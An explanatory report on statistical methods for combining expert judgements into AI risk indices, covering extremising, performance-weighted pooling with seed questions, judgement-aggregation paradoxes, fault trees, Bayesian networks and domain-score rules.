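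*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) extremises the geometric mean of odds instead. On forecasts by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events, this method had better Brier scores than the other formulas it was compared with. Even without extremising, the geometric mean of odds scored better than the arithmetic mean and the median.

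Data from the forecasting site Metaculus are less favourable to extremising. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, with recent forecasts counting for more, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. Extremising the geometric mean by a factor of 2.5 improved its Brier score only to 0.115. It also worsened the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more severely, from 0.370 to 0.386. (The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so lower is better here too.)

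### Why the evidence does not carry over to rare catastrophes

The factors from the tournament would make AI catastrophe look very unlikely if applied to the five experts' answers. The factor for the mean of the tournament's more expert group, 2.43, would lower the five experts' mean from 10.5% to 0.55%. The factor for that group's median, 1.78, would lower the five experts' median from 2% to 0.1%, which equals the lowest answer on the panel.

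The formula does this because it assumes that someone without information would start from 50%. That is plausible for many political questions, but an expert who knows little about a rare disaster may start from a much lower figure. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, therefore measure extremising from the base rate, the probability that everyone would give before seeing any specific evidence. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. Similarly, when both inspectors say 40%, the usual formula with a factor of 1.5 lowers the figure to 35%, while the true rate is 80%.

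A version of the formula that allows for the base rate b is:

log-odds of result = log-odds of b + a × (average log-odds − log-odds of b)

With a factor of 1.5, the five experts' pooled 2.3% becomes:

| Assumed base rate | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4% |
| 1% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% (the usual formula) | 0.37% |

An index could therefore be above or below both the 10% and the 1% threshold, depending on a base rate that nobody can look up. Choosing a base rate also means taking a side in the dispute over precedents between the sceptical and concerned groups in the 2023 study.

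The factor is just as hard to choose. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that one should extremise less when experts share information, and sometimes even move the average back towards the base rate. They note that experts often use similar models or have similar training. Members of AI risk panels probably share information too, especially after a discussion. Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted their own formulas to large sets of forecasts about loan defaults and defective used cars, and could use thousands of known outcomes to work out how much to adjust, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

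Good Brier scores on ordinary questions are weak evidence of accuracy on very small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 2.3%, someone who says 0.37% can expect a Brier score only 0.0004 worse than someone who says 2.3%, even though the expected number of deaths differs by a factor of six between the two forecasts. That difference in score is about a hundredth of the improvement that Baron and colleagues got by extremising the more expert group's mean.

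One of the two reasons for extremising, that experts make errors when they put their beliefs into numbers, does apply to rare events, but it is an argument against the arithmetic mean. Suppose three experts all have 1% in mind, but one gives a number ten times too low and another gives one ten times too high. The arithmetic mean of their answers (0.1%, 1% and 10%) is 3.7%, while the median and the geometric mean of odds are both close to 1% without extremising.

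### Simple averages or elaborate rules

*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the best case for the arithmetic mean. If one expert is right and the others add no information, but nobody knows which expert is right, the correct probability is the mean of their answers. For the five experts, a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 40% contributes 8 percentage points to that mean. Expected losses also rise in proportion to probability, so someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should take the 40% seriously.

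A commenter on the post objected with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and one puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem well worth buying. Another commenter replied with an example in which the estimates are the same but the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine judge by the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth says 1 in 10, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

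The best formula depends on why the answers differ. If the experts broadly agree but struggle to put small probabilities into numbers, the median or the geometric mean of odds is better. If they hold rival theories, any of which could be right, the arithmetic mean is better. Both are probably true of panels on AI risk, but the lasting disagreement in the 2023 study seems to come more from rival theories than from difficulty with small probabilities.

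More elaborate formulas use data to estimate such things as how far the experts' information overlaps or how cautious their answers are. Ranjan and Gneiting correct underconfidence by passing the average through a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. They tried this on forecasts of rain, where there is a new outcome every day. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) notes that complex models need large training sets, which human experts seldom provide, and that simple averages are generally thought to do better in most cases. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that any complicated processing of expert judgements about safety beats simple ways of combining them. That is a reason to leave out extremising and fitted curves, but it doesn't settle which simple formula to use.

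Dietrich and List suggest choosing the formula according to what the collective opinion is for. If it should represent the group fairly, equal weight for each member is a natural choice, and they think this can justify arithmetic averaging. If it should be as accurate as possible, they think arithmetic averaging is hard to justify and the formula should depend on what information the members share. For an AI risk index, fair representation resembles calibration against experts, and accuracy resembles calibration against outcomes. A publisher who aims only to represent the experts can defend the mean or the median without claiming that either is the true probability, but one who aims for accuracy has no outcomes with which to test the formula.

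### Publishing every answer

The safest course is to follow the IDEA guide and publish every answer, anonymously if necessary. Readers could then apply their own formula and see that the five experts' 10.5% depends mostly on one person's answer. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the subject, also covers imprecise probabilities, which represent a group's opinion by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For the five experts, the simplest such set would be the range from 0.1% to 40%.

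Reporting that range is honest, but the range is too wide for many decisions, such as whether a regulator should approve a model or delay it. It also depends only on the highest and lowest of the five answers, so listing all five would be more useful. Newspapers that want one figure will pick one or calculate their own, perhaps with a formula that the publisher would reject.

A publisher can meet both needs by giving one headline figure beside the full list of answers. Either the median or the mean would do, but showing both is better. For the five experts, the gap between the median of 2% and the mean of 10.5% shows that a few high answers are pulling up the mean. The publisher should choose the headline formula before seeing the answers, so that it can't pick the one that gives the most convenient result. It should also keep the same formula from one edition to the next. If it switched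 from the mean to the median, the headline figure would fall by four fifths even if none of the five experts had changed their answers.

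## Should experts with a better record count for more?

An average with equal weights gives a habitually overconfident expert as much influence as a careful one. The best-known alternative is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. It still takes an arithmetic mean, but weights each expert by how well they do on test questions. It is called classical because Cooke treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests it against data, as in classical statistics.

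### How the classical model sets the weights

Organisers ask each expert target questions, which the organisers need answered, and seed questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a panel of nine experts on the damage done by foreign species that ships brought into the Great Lakes. The target questions included what fishing there would be worth if those species had never arrived. The 13 seed questions were about figures such as the weight of fish landed in 2006, which US agencies had not yet published.

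For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall in them.

The calibration score measures how far the actual shares are from the expected ones. If N is the number of seed questions, s the share of true answers that fell in a part and p the expected share, the test statistic is:

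T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten seed questions. Ana's counts of true answers in the four parts are 1, 4, 4 and 1. Ben's ranges are too narrow, and his counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3.

| Part | p | Ana's s | Ana's s × ln(s / p) | Ben's s | Ben's s × ln(s / p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% point | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| 5% to 50% point | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
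| 50% to 95% point | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% point | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| Sum | | | 0.044 | | 0.751 |

Multiplying the sums by 20 gives a T of 0.89 for Ana and 15.0 for Ben. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentages were exactly right would get a T at least this large by chance. Under the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, the score is 0.83 for Ana and 0.0018 for Ben.

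Small differences in this score mean little. With ten questions nobody can score above 0.83, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall below the expert's 5% point. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two experts who give identical ranges. One scores 0.83, while the other, who gets four of the medians exactly right, scores only 0.39 because an answer equal to the median counts as below it. They add that the chi-square approximation is poor with ten questions, and suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

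An expert could score fairly well on calibration with ranges too wide to be useful, so the classical model also has an information score. For one question, this score is Σ p × ln(p / r), where r is the share of the whole scale that a part covers. If Ana's three points for a percentage are 30, 50 and 70, the four parts cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the scale, and her score is 0.55. If Ben's points are 40, 50 and 60, his score is 1.15. The organisers average these scores over all the seed questions.

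An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. If those information scores are typical of Ana and Ben, her product is 0.46 and his is 0.002, so she gets more than 99% of the weight. Ben's ranges are half as wide as hers, which doubles his information score, but his calibration score is about 460 times lower.

The last step is to set a cut-off, and experts whose calibration score is below it get no weight. To choose it, the organisers try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, pool the experts who remain, and score the pool on the seed questions as if it were a single expert. They keep the cut-off that gives the pool the highest product. In the Great Lakes study, calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to a few billionths, and seven of the nine experts got no weight. The weighted pool scored 0.93 on calibration, compared with 0.04 for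 the equal-weight pool. The two pools gave similar medians for the damage, but the equal-weight ranges were about a third wider.

With a cut-off, experts who answer many questions maximise their expected weight only by stating what they really believe. Clemen (2008) asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* whether they also have a reason to be honest on each single question. Cooke (2008) replied in *Response to discussants*, defending the scoring of whole sets of answers with an example of two forecasters who each give probabilities of rain from 5% to 95% over 1,000 days. It rains exactly as often as the first forecaster says. It never rains when the second says less than 50%, and always rains when she says more. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has a better Brier score than the first, 0.08 compared with 0.17 (lower is better).

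Cooke sees this as a fault in Brier-type scores. But the second forecaster has perfect resolution, which makes her more useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Cooke's argument is stronger if users take the stated percentages at face value, as regulators might when comparing an index with a fixed limit on risk.

### The evidence from real panels

Professional standing doesn't guarantee a good score. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke review, only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05 on calibration, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Reputation is a poor guide to performance, as in the Great Barrier Reef study. In a review of six panels that Colson and Cooke cite, experts' rankings of one another correlated with publications and years of experience, but not with performance. Giving famous researchers more weight may therefore not improve the index.

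*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) collected 45 panels on subjects such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes and dams. In 44 of them, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information. But the comparison used the same seed questions that the organisers had used to set the weights, which gave performance weights an unfair advantage.

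Clemen's more important test used questions that played no part in setting the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of the 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least that many about 21% of the time.

Cooke replied that this test is probably biased, and *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains why with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. The coin lands heads five times and tails five times, so the experts get equal weight and their pooled forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert's forecast fits the remaining nine tosses four times as well as the second's, and so gets four times the weight.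 The pooled forecast now gives tails only a 32% chance, although the removed toss it is tested on was tails. Whichever toss the analyst removes, the weights shift against its result, whereas new tosses could fall either way.

Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 larger studies in half, and used each half to set weights for the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. With two equally good methods and independent comparisons, that many wins would happen about 0.5% of the time. (Cooke gives 0.12%, which is the chance of 21 or more.)

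Later tests split the seed questions in many more ways. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, as Colson and Cooke report. Colson and Cooke set weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended that test to 49 studies.

| Test | Questions used for testing | Performance weights better |
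|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens | The same ones that set the weights | 44 of 45 |
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke | The other half | 20 of 26 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke | The remaining 20% | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | The remaining 20% | 42 of 49 |

Many studies appear in several rows, but 42 wins out of 49 would still be extremely unlikely if weighting made no difference.

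The gain is smaller on new questions. In the 33 studies, the product for performance weights was typically 3.4 times that for equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on the others. The gain also comes entirely from narrower ranges, because calibration was worse. On new questions in the 49 studies, calibration scores averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss in exchange for much more informative ranges. That is reasonable for estimating fish catches, but someone who mainly fears underestimating a disaster might prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

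Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates with the truth. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weight pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and pooling the full distributions. Weighting by performance reduced the remaining error by only about 11%.

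The best evidence that some experts are better than others comes from another of their tests. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of several people's answers. The real experts' scores differed far more than the imaginary experts' scores, which would be unlikely if the differences were only luck. Skill therefore persists from one seed question to another within a study. It is much harder to check whether it persists on the target questions, because organisers later learned the answers to those in only two of the 45 early studies.

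### Seed questions for AI

Touzet and colleagues list calibrated expert judgement among the technical advances that AI risk modelling needs. None of the 45 early panels dealt with AI, but suitable questions are not hard to invent. Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close they are to the target and by whether the answer exists yet. Suppose the target is the worldwide damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2030:

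| | Same subject | Neighbouring subject |
|---|---|---|
| Answer comes out later | Losses from AI-assisted fraud in a police force's next annual report (best) | The next flagship model's score on a hacking benchmark (acceptable) |
| Answer exists but is unpublished | AI-assisted attacks that an insurer recorded last year (acceptable) | An evaluator's results from testing an unreleased model last month (last resort) |

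Another advantage of asking about future results is that nobody can look up the answer. If the questions are about results that exist but haven't been published, an employee of the company that built the model may already know the score. That employee would then gain weight for having seen the score, which doesn't show how well they judge uncertainty.

Another weakness of benchmark results is that they tend to rise together. If AI progresses faster than an expert expected, the true scores on ten benchmarks may all land above the expert's 95% points. The calibration test would then count ten separate misses for one mistake. Cooke and Goossens met a similar problem in a study of Dutch dikes, where they counted 47 seed questions as ten because many of the answers were related. Anyone organising expert judgements on AI risk should therefore mix benchmark scores with questions about crime, regulation,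 investment and accidents.

Incident counts are hard to use as seed questions for different reasons. If an expert expects one serious incident next year, the only lower count they can give as their 5% point is zero, and the actual count can't fall below that. Counts in the hundreds avoid this problem, but they mostly cover minor incidents. Experts may also know less about yearly counts than organisers assume. Cooke and Goossens report that a panel on space debris had to estimate how many tracked pieces entered orbit each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts assumed steady growth, but the actual numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens call this choice of seed questions unsuccessful.

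### From seed questions to catastrophe

There is some reason to think that skill on such questions carries over to questions about catastrophe. Ben's narrow ranges suggest that he tends to be overconfident, and he may be overconfident about catastrophe too. Cooke and Goossens ask whether an expert who was confidently wrong on every question that could be checked should have as much influence as one who was accurate and informative. Most people would say no if the checked questions were relevant.

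An expert's record may not be relevant to the risk judgement they are asked to make. Experts' scores on general-knowledge questions don't predict their scores in their own field, and Hanea and Nane doubt that skill transfers between types of task. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depended on one another. Forecasting benchmark scores tests knowledge of AI capability, which is only one input to a risk estimate.

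The three points that experts state also give almost no information about rare events. Suppose two experts give ranges for the number of deaths AI will cause in 2030. One thinks there is a 2% chance of more than a million deaths, and the other thinks the chance is 0.02%. A million deaths lies above the 95% point for both experts, so they could state the same three points and get the same score even though their probabilities for the catastrophe differ by a factor of 100.

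Organisers could add a 99% point, but testing it would take many questions. Suppose the true answers exceed an expert's 99% points 3% of the time, three times as often as they should. In 100 seed questions, the expert would typically have three misses. But a perfectly calibrated expert would have three or more misses about 8% of the time.

Asking for probabilities of yes-or-no events wouldn't solve the problem. Cooke designed a version of the model for such probabilities, but organisers have rarely used it, and Hanea and Nane say it needs many more seed questions. Experts in that version typically sort events into probability groups from 10% to 90%, so a catastrophe with a 1% probability doesn't fit any group. An organiser could weight experts by their answers to questions about quantities and then apply those weights to their probabilities of catastrophe, but that assumes performance on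 one task carries over to the other, which Hanea and Nane doubt.

On a divided panel, that assumption could decide the result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Suppose every expert gave their own group's median and had the same information score, but one group did as well as Ana on the seed questions and the other did as badly as Ben. The index would show about 20% if the concerned group had done well, and 0.16% if the sceptics had. Questions about technical progress might favour one group and questions about social disruption the other, so whoever wrote the seed questions could set the level without knowing it.

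Cooke and Goossens recommend expert judgement for quantities that nobody can measure in practice but that are related to ones people can measure. For example, a chemical's toxicity in humans can be related to data from animals. They advise against performance weights if no relevant seed questions exist. Such questions are easy to find for cyberattack losses. For an AI system that permanently escapes human control, the closest available evidence comes from laboratory tests and minor incidents, and experts disagree about how much can be learned from it.

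### Why an organiser may still prefer equal weights

Performance weights can leave only a few members of a large panel with any influence. In 15 of the 45 early panels, a single expert received all the weight. Cooke and Goossens reply that experts with zero weight still have value, because their knowledge is usually already in the pool, and show that the result could hold up if an expert were removed. This is a fair statistical answer, but a publisher would struggle to defend in public an index presented as the judgement of 100 experts if it used only one expert's answers.

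Equal weights can also be part of a deliberate compromise that Cooke and Goossens call political consensus, in which organisers invite equal numbers from each interested group and give everyone the same weight. European and American regulators chose their panels on the consequences of nuclear accidents this way. The organisers of an AI risk index may have similar reasons to use equal weights if they need companies, campaigners and governments to trust it.

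Weighting experts well also takes more seed questions than most AI panels could manage. Colson and Cooke found that removing one seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions, up from the eight to ten in earlier guidance. If each of the 24 risks in the 2026 Delphi study needed its own set, the organisers would have to write 360 questions. Cooke and Goossens say fatigue sets in after two hours, and that most of their studies took one to three months of staff time for a single panel.

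Experts may refuse to take the test. Cooke and Goossens say that experts have overwhelmingly supported it, and their studies name the panellists without linking names to answers. But people who refused would not appear in their data. A prominent AI researcher whose views are well known might also be easy to identify from the answers alone. If the most prominent experts refuse, the panel loses their knowledge.

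Equal weights also rarely fail badly. In the 33 later studies, the equal-weight pool's calibration score was never below 0.04, even though most individual experts scored far lower. The pool's score was 0.05 or below in seven of the 45 early panels. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the pool's calibration is acceptable.

An organiser can therefore ask seed questions without using them to set weights. For an AI risk index, I would be cautious about weighting experts by their answers until there is evidence that skill on seed questions transfers to judging AI risk.

 

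The panel would answer 15 or more seed questions, and the publisher would report how the equal-weight pool scored. If the score were poor, readers would have reason to distrust the ranges. If it were good, the publisher could keep equal weights for the headline figure and print the performance-weighted figure beside it, so readers could see how much the result depends on which experts did well on the seed questions.

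## How can specialists who each know one part be combined?

Weighting experts by their records makes sense only if they all answer the same question. A technical team assessing an AI model may have one expert on what the model can do, one on its safeguards and one on the people who might misuse it. None of them alone can judge the overall risk well, and merging their verdicts can give a result that contradicts the reasons for it.

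### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a team calls a risk "high" only if the model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards are inadequate. Three experts answer both questions:

| | Dangerous capability? | Inadequate safeguards? | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The team's majority views are inconsistent even though each expert's own views are consistent. Most members think the capability is dangerous and most think the safeguards are inadequate, yet most deny that the risk is high. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss this as the "discursive dilemma", or "doctrinal paradox". The second name comes from law, where a court with several judges can face the same problem.

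Other voting rules don't solve this problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always give complete and consistent answers to linked questions like these if it meets three conditions. The conditions are that it accepts any consistent set of answers from each member, gives all members equal weight, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question.

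In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, List describes the main ways to resolve this conflict. In the premise-based procedure, the team votes on the capability and the safeguards, then works out the risk from the results, which here gives "high". In the conclusion-based procedure, the team votes only on the risk, which gives "not high".

Under the premise-based procedure, the publisher announces a high risk that two of the three experts deny. The procedure also gives experts a reason to misreport. Expert B thinks the safeguards are adequate, so she disagrees with "high". If she falsely says that the capability is harmless, the majority on that question changes and the team reports the verdict she wanted. An expert with ties to the developer might be tempted to do this.

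The conclusion-based procedure gives no reasons, so a developer wouldn't know whether to restrict the model's abilities or strengthen its safeguards. It also often misses real danger. Suppose 11 experts are each right 70% of the time on each question, and all their errors are independent. If the risk is high, each expert recognises both facts only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and a majority vote on the risk itself detects the danger only 47% of the time. Separate majority votes on the two facts are each right 92% of the time, so the premise-based procedure detects the danger 85% of the time.

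The premise-based procedure also raises more false alarms. If the capability is dangerous but the safeguards are adequate, it wrongly reports a high risk about 7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the conclusion-based procedure. For most AI risk indices the extra false alarms are worth accepting, because missing a real danger usually does more harm than a false alarm.

In List's "distributed" version, specialists vote only on the question they know. Fewer people then vote on each question, but a modest gain in accuracy can make up for this. If 50 people are each right 60% of the time when they all vote on both questions, splitting them into two groups of 25 gives better results once specialising raises each person's accuracy above 64%.

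If only one specialist answers each question, nobody else's answer can offset that specialist's errors. To match the 11 generalists in the example, each specialist would have to be right 92% of the time. The result also depends on who answers which question. Three of the six ways to assign the two questions to two different members of the team in the table produce "high".

### Whether to multiply or average first

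Probabilities raise the same problem. Suppose one expert gives a 0.9 chance that a model has a dangerous capability and a 0.1 chance that its safeguards would then fail. Another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each expert's two probabilities gives a 0.09 chance that both things happen, so the average is also 0.09. But averaging the experts' answers for each part first, then multiplying, gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

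For two factors, a and b, the general relation is:

average of (a × b) = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is the average, across experts, of the product of each expert's distances from the two averages. Here it is −0.16, because each expert is 0.4 above the average on one part and 0.4 below it on the other. When the same expert is high on both parts, the covariance is positive, and averaging the experts' products gives a larger figure than multiplying their averages. In an example from *Effects of Different Methods of Aggregation of Probabilities* (Olaleye, 2013), one expert gives three steps probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. Averaging the products gives 0.153, and multiplying the averages gives 0.099.

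Baker and Olaleye (2013), in *Combining Experts*, found that averaging the experts' estimates of each part before multiplying the parts leads to smaller errors than multiplying first. One reason is that some people are consistently pessimistic or optimistic. Suppose the true chance of each of two independent parts is 0.5, but a pessimist says 0.7 for both and an optimist says 0.3 for both. Averaging each part first cancels their errors and gives the correct 0.25. Multiplying first gives 0.49 and 0.09, which average 0.29. In Olaleye's model, multiplying first makes this bias n times as large with n experts as averaging first does. Baker and Olaleye found that the difference between the methods may be small on average but can matter in individual decisions.

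That result assumes that experts mean the same thing by each part. Suppose the model is trained to refuse dangerous requests. One expert counts the refusals as a safeguard, so he gives 0.9 for the capability and 0.1 for the safeguards failing. The other counts them as a limit on what the model can do, so she gives 0.1 and 0.9. Both put the risk at 0.09, but averaging each part separately gives 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.25. The increase comes only from mixing their definitions, so a team should agree on what each part covers before averaging.

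Geometric means of the probabilities avoid the problem of order, since 0.3 × 0.3 is also 0.09, but the resulting chances of all possible outcomes may not add up to 100%.

### Giving each specialist a part of a causal model

A specialist who knows only one part can't estimate the product at all. The team then needs a model of how the parts lead to harm, with each specialist supplying the probabilities for one part. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a framework of this kind, and Touzet and colleagues quote its formula for the chance of a harmful scenario:

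P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose the capabilities expert puts the first factor at 60%, the expert on attackers puts the second at 30%, and the safeguards expert puts the third at 10%. The chance of harm is then their product, 1.8%.

A fault tree extends this to several routes. It starts from the harm and works back to its causes, joining them with AND gates where the harm needs all of them and OR gates where any one is enough. If attackers could also cause the same harm by stealing the model, and that route independently has a 1% chance, an OR gate gives a combined chance of 1 − 0.982 × 0.99, or 2.8%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies a 1975 study of reactor safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the first large-scale use of such trees.

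A Bayesian network is more flexible. It is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (Barons, Fonseca and colleagues, 2020) uses a network that changes over time to connect the work of different expert panels. Each panel accepts the other panels' judgements on their own subjects and can update its part of the network without changing the others. But all the panels must first agree on the network's structure. If they strongly disagree about whether one variable affects another, the organisers initially assume that it does, unless most people think the effect is weak.

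### Dependence between the parts

Specialists can each be right about their own part and still get the wrong answer when their estimates are combined. Leonelli, Barons and Smith (2018), in *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference*, give an example with two panels, one studying whether food is poisonous and the other whether food-safety checks catch it. The public is exposed only if the food is poisonous and the checks fail. In 100 imaginary trials, each of these events happens 50 times, but they happen together only 5 times. If each panel sees only its own results, it reports a probability of 0.5, and multiplying the two gives a 0.25 probability of exposure. The full results would give about 0.05.

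For AI, the error may well go the other way. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has about a 3% chance of succeeding. If they all depend on the same ability, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%.

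One remedy is to ask experts about each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, as SaferAI does in its cyber models (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025). Another is to make the common cause a separate variable. For example, flooding can disrupt both growing and distributing food, so Barons and colleagues recommend taking the flood forecast from one panel and using it for both parts.

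General ability could play the same role for an AI model. Suppose the capabilities expert thinks the next model is equally likely to be strong or ordinary, and the other specialists answer for each case:

| | Attack plan works | Safeguards fail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the model is strong | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| If the model is ordinary | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average of the two cases | 50% | 30% | 23% |

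If the specialists had given only their averages, the team would have multiplied 50% by 30% and got 15%.

Shared evidence can also connect the parts. Suppose testers use a model to plan an attack and get past its safeguards. Their report is evidence about both the capability and the safeguards. If each specialist reads only the half about their own part, the team may miss that both things happened in the same tests, as in the food example. Leonelli and colleagues show that panels can safely work separately if, among other conditions, the evidence one panel collects about its own part gives no further information about the others' parts. A team can handle a report like this by having the specialists study it together.

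Each quantity added to a model also creates more possible dependencies. Jackson and colleagues note that five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and that most current models assume the quantities are independent. In a Bayesian network, an event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks for setting limits on risk, but does not settle whether one large network or several smaller ones would work better.

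### Missing routes and false precision

A fault tree covers only the routes that its makers thought of. If they leave some out and estimate the others correctly, the total is too low. At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants warned that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound. A lower bound can help a company choose between safeguards, but it can't show that a model is safe enough to release.

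This problem is worse for AI than for a power grid. Engineers can divide a grid into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that modern AI systems can't easily be divided this way, and that they can fail in new ways that aren't in the diagram.

A team can add a branch for "anything else", though nobody specialises in that. It can also ask some experts to estimate the total risk directly. If they say 5% and the tree gives 2%, either the tree lacks important routes or the experts are overestimating the risk. The comparison doesn't show which, but it gives the team a reason to look for more routes before publishing 2%.

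Multiplying many uncertain figures can also make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a scenario has six steps, and the specialists think each has a chance somewhere between 50% and 80%. Using 65% for every step gives 7.5% for the whole scenario, while using 50% gives 1.6% and using 80% gives 26%. The result is unlikely to be at either extreme if the specialists' errors are independent, but it could be if they all misjudge AI in the same direction. So the team should carry the ranges through the calculation instead of a single number for each step. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands, such as powers of ten, when there are few past cases.

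Dividing a risk into parts shows where people disagree, which is useful even when the total is uncertain. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. If the same safeguard ranks as the most useful in every model, a company can act on that result even if the models' estimates of the total risk differ.

### When a strong domain hides a weak one

Many indices don't model how harm happens. They score several domains and average the scores, so a good result in one domain can offset a dangerous result in another. Suppose two developers get these scores on a scale from 0 to 4:

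| Developer | Security | Incident response | Control of advanced AI | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Y | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

X has the higher average, although it is barely prepared to control advanced AI. Under a minimum rule, which uses the lowest domain score as the overall score, Y ranks first.

The choice of rule should depend on how the domains are connected. If a failure in any one domain could cause a catastrophe (an OR gate), the lowest score matters most. If several layers of protection would all have to fail (an AND gate), a strong layer makes up for a weak one, and a minimum rule would be too harsh. For example, a developer with weak filters on its model's answers but excellent checks on who can use the model may be fairly safe from misuse by strangers. But excellent incident reports don't make up for being unable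 to control an AI system.

A minimum rule also gives no credit for improvements outside the lowest-scoring domain, and it is sensitive to random error. Suppose a developer deserves a 2.0 in every domain, but the scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its lowest score will average about 1.4 with six domains and about 1.2 with ten, so adding domains would make the developer look worse even if its practices stayed the same.

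A compromise is to use the average but cap it at one point above the lowest score. X would then get 1.5 and Y would keep its 2.3. If X raised its score for controlling advanced AI from 0.5 to 1.0, its overall score would rise to 2.0, so X would have a strong reason to fix its worst problem first.

### Harsh and lenient raters

Domain scores also depend on who gives them. When reviewers grade only the domains assigned to them, as in the Future of Life Institute's index, a low score can result from poor practices or a strict reviewer.

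Overlapping assignments can separate the two explanations. Suppose Lena grades security and gives an average of 3.0, while Omar grades governance and gives an average of 2.0 to the same companies. Governance looks a full point worse. The organisers then ask Omar to grade security as well, and he gives an average of 2.5:

| | Security | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | 3.0 | not graded |
| Omar | 2.5 | 2.0 |

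Omar is half a point stricter than Lena on security. If he is equally strict on governance, Lena would have given it 2.5, and only half of the original gap reflects worse practices.

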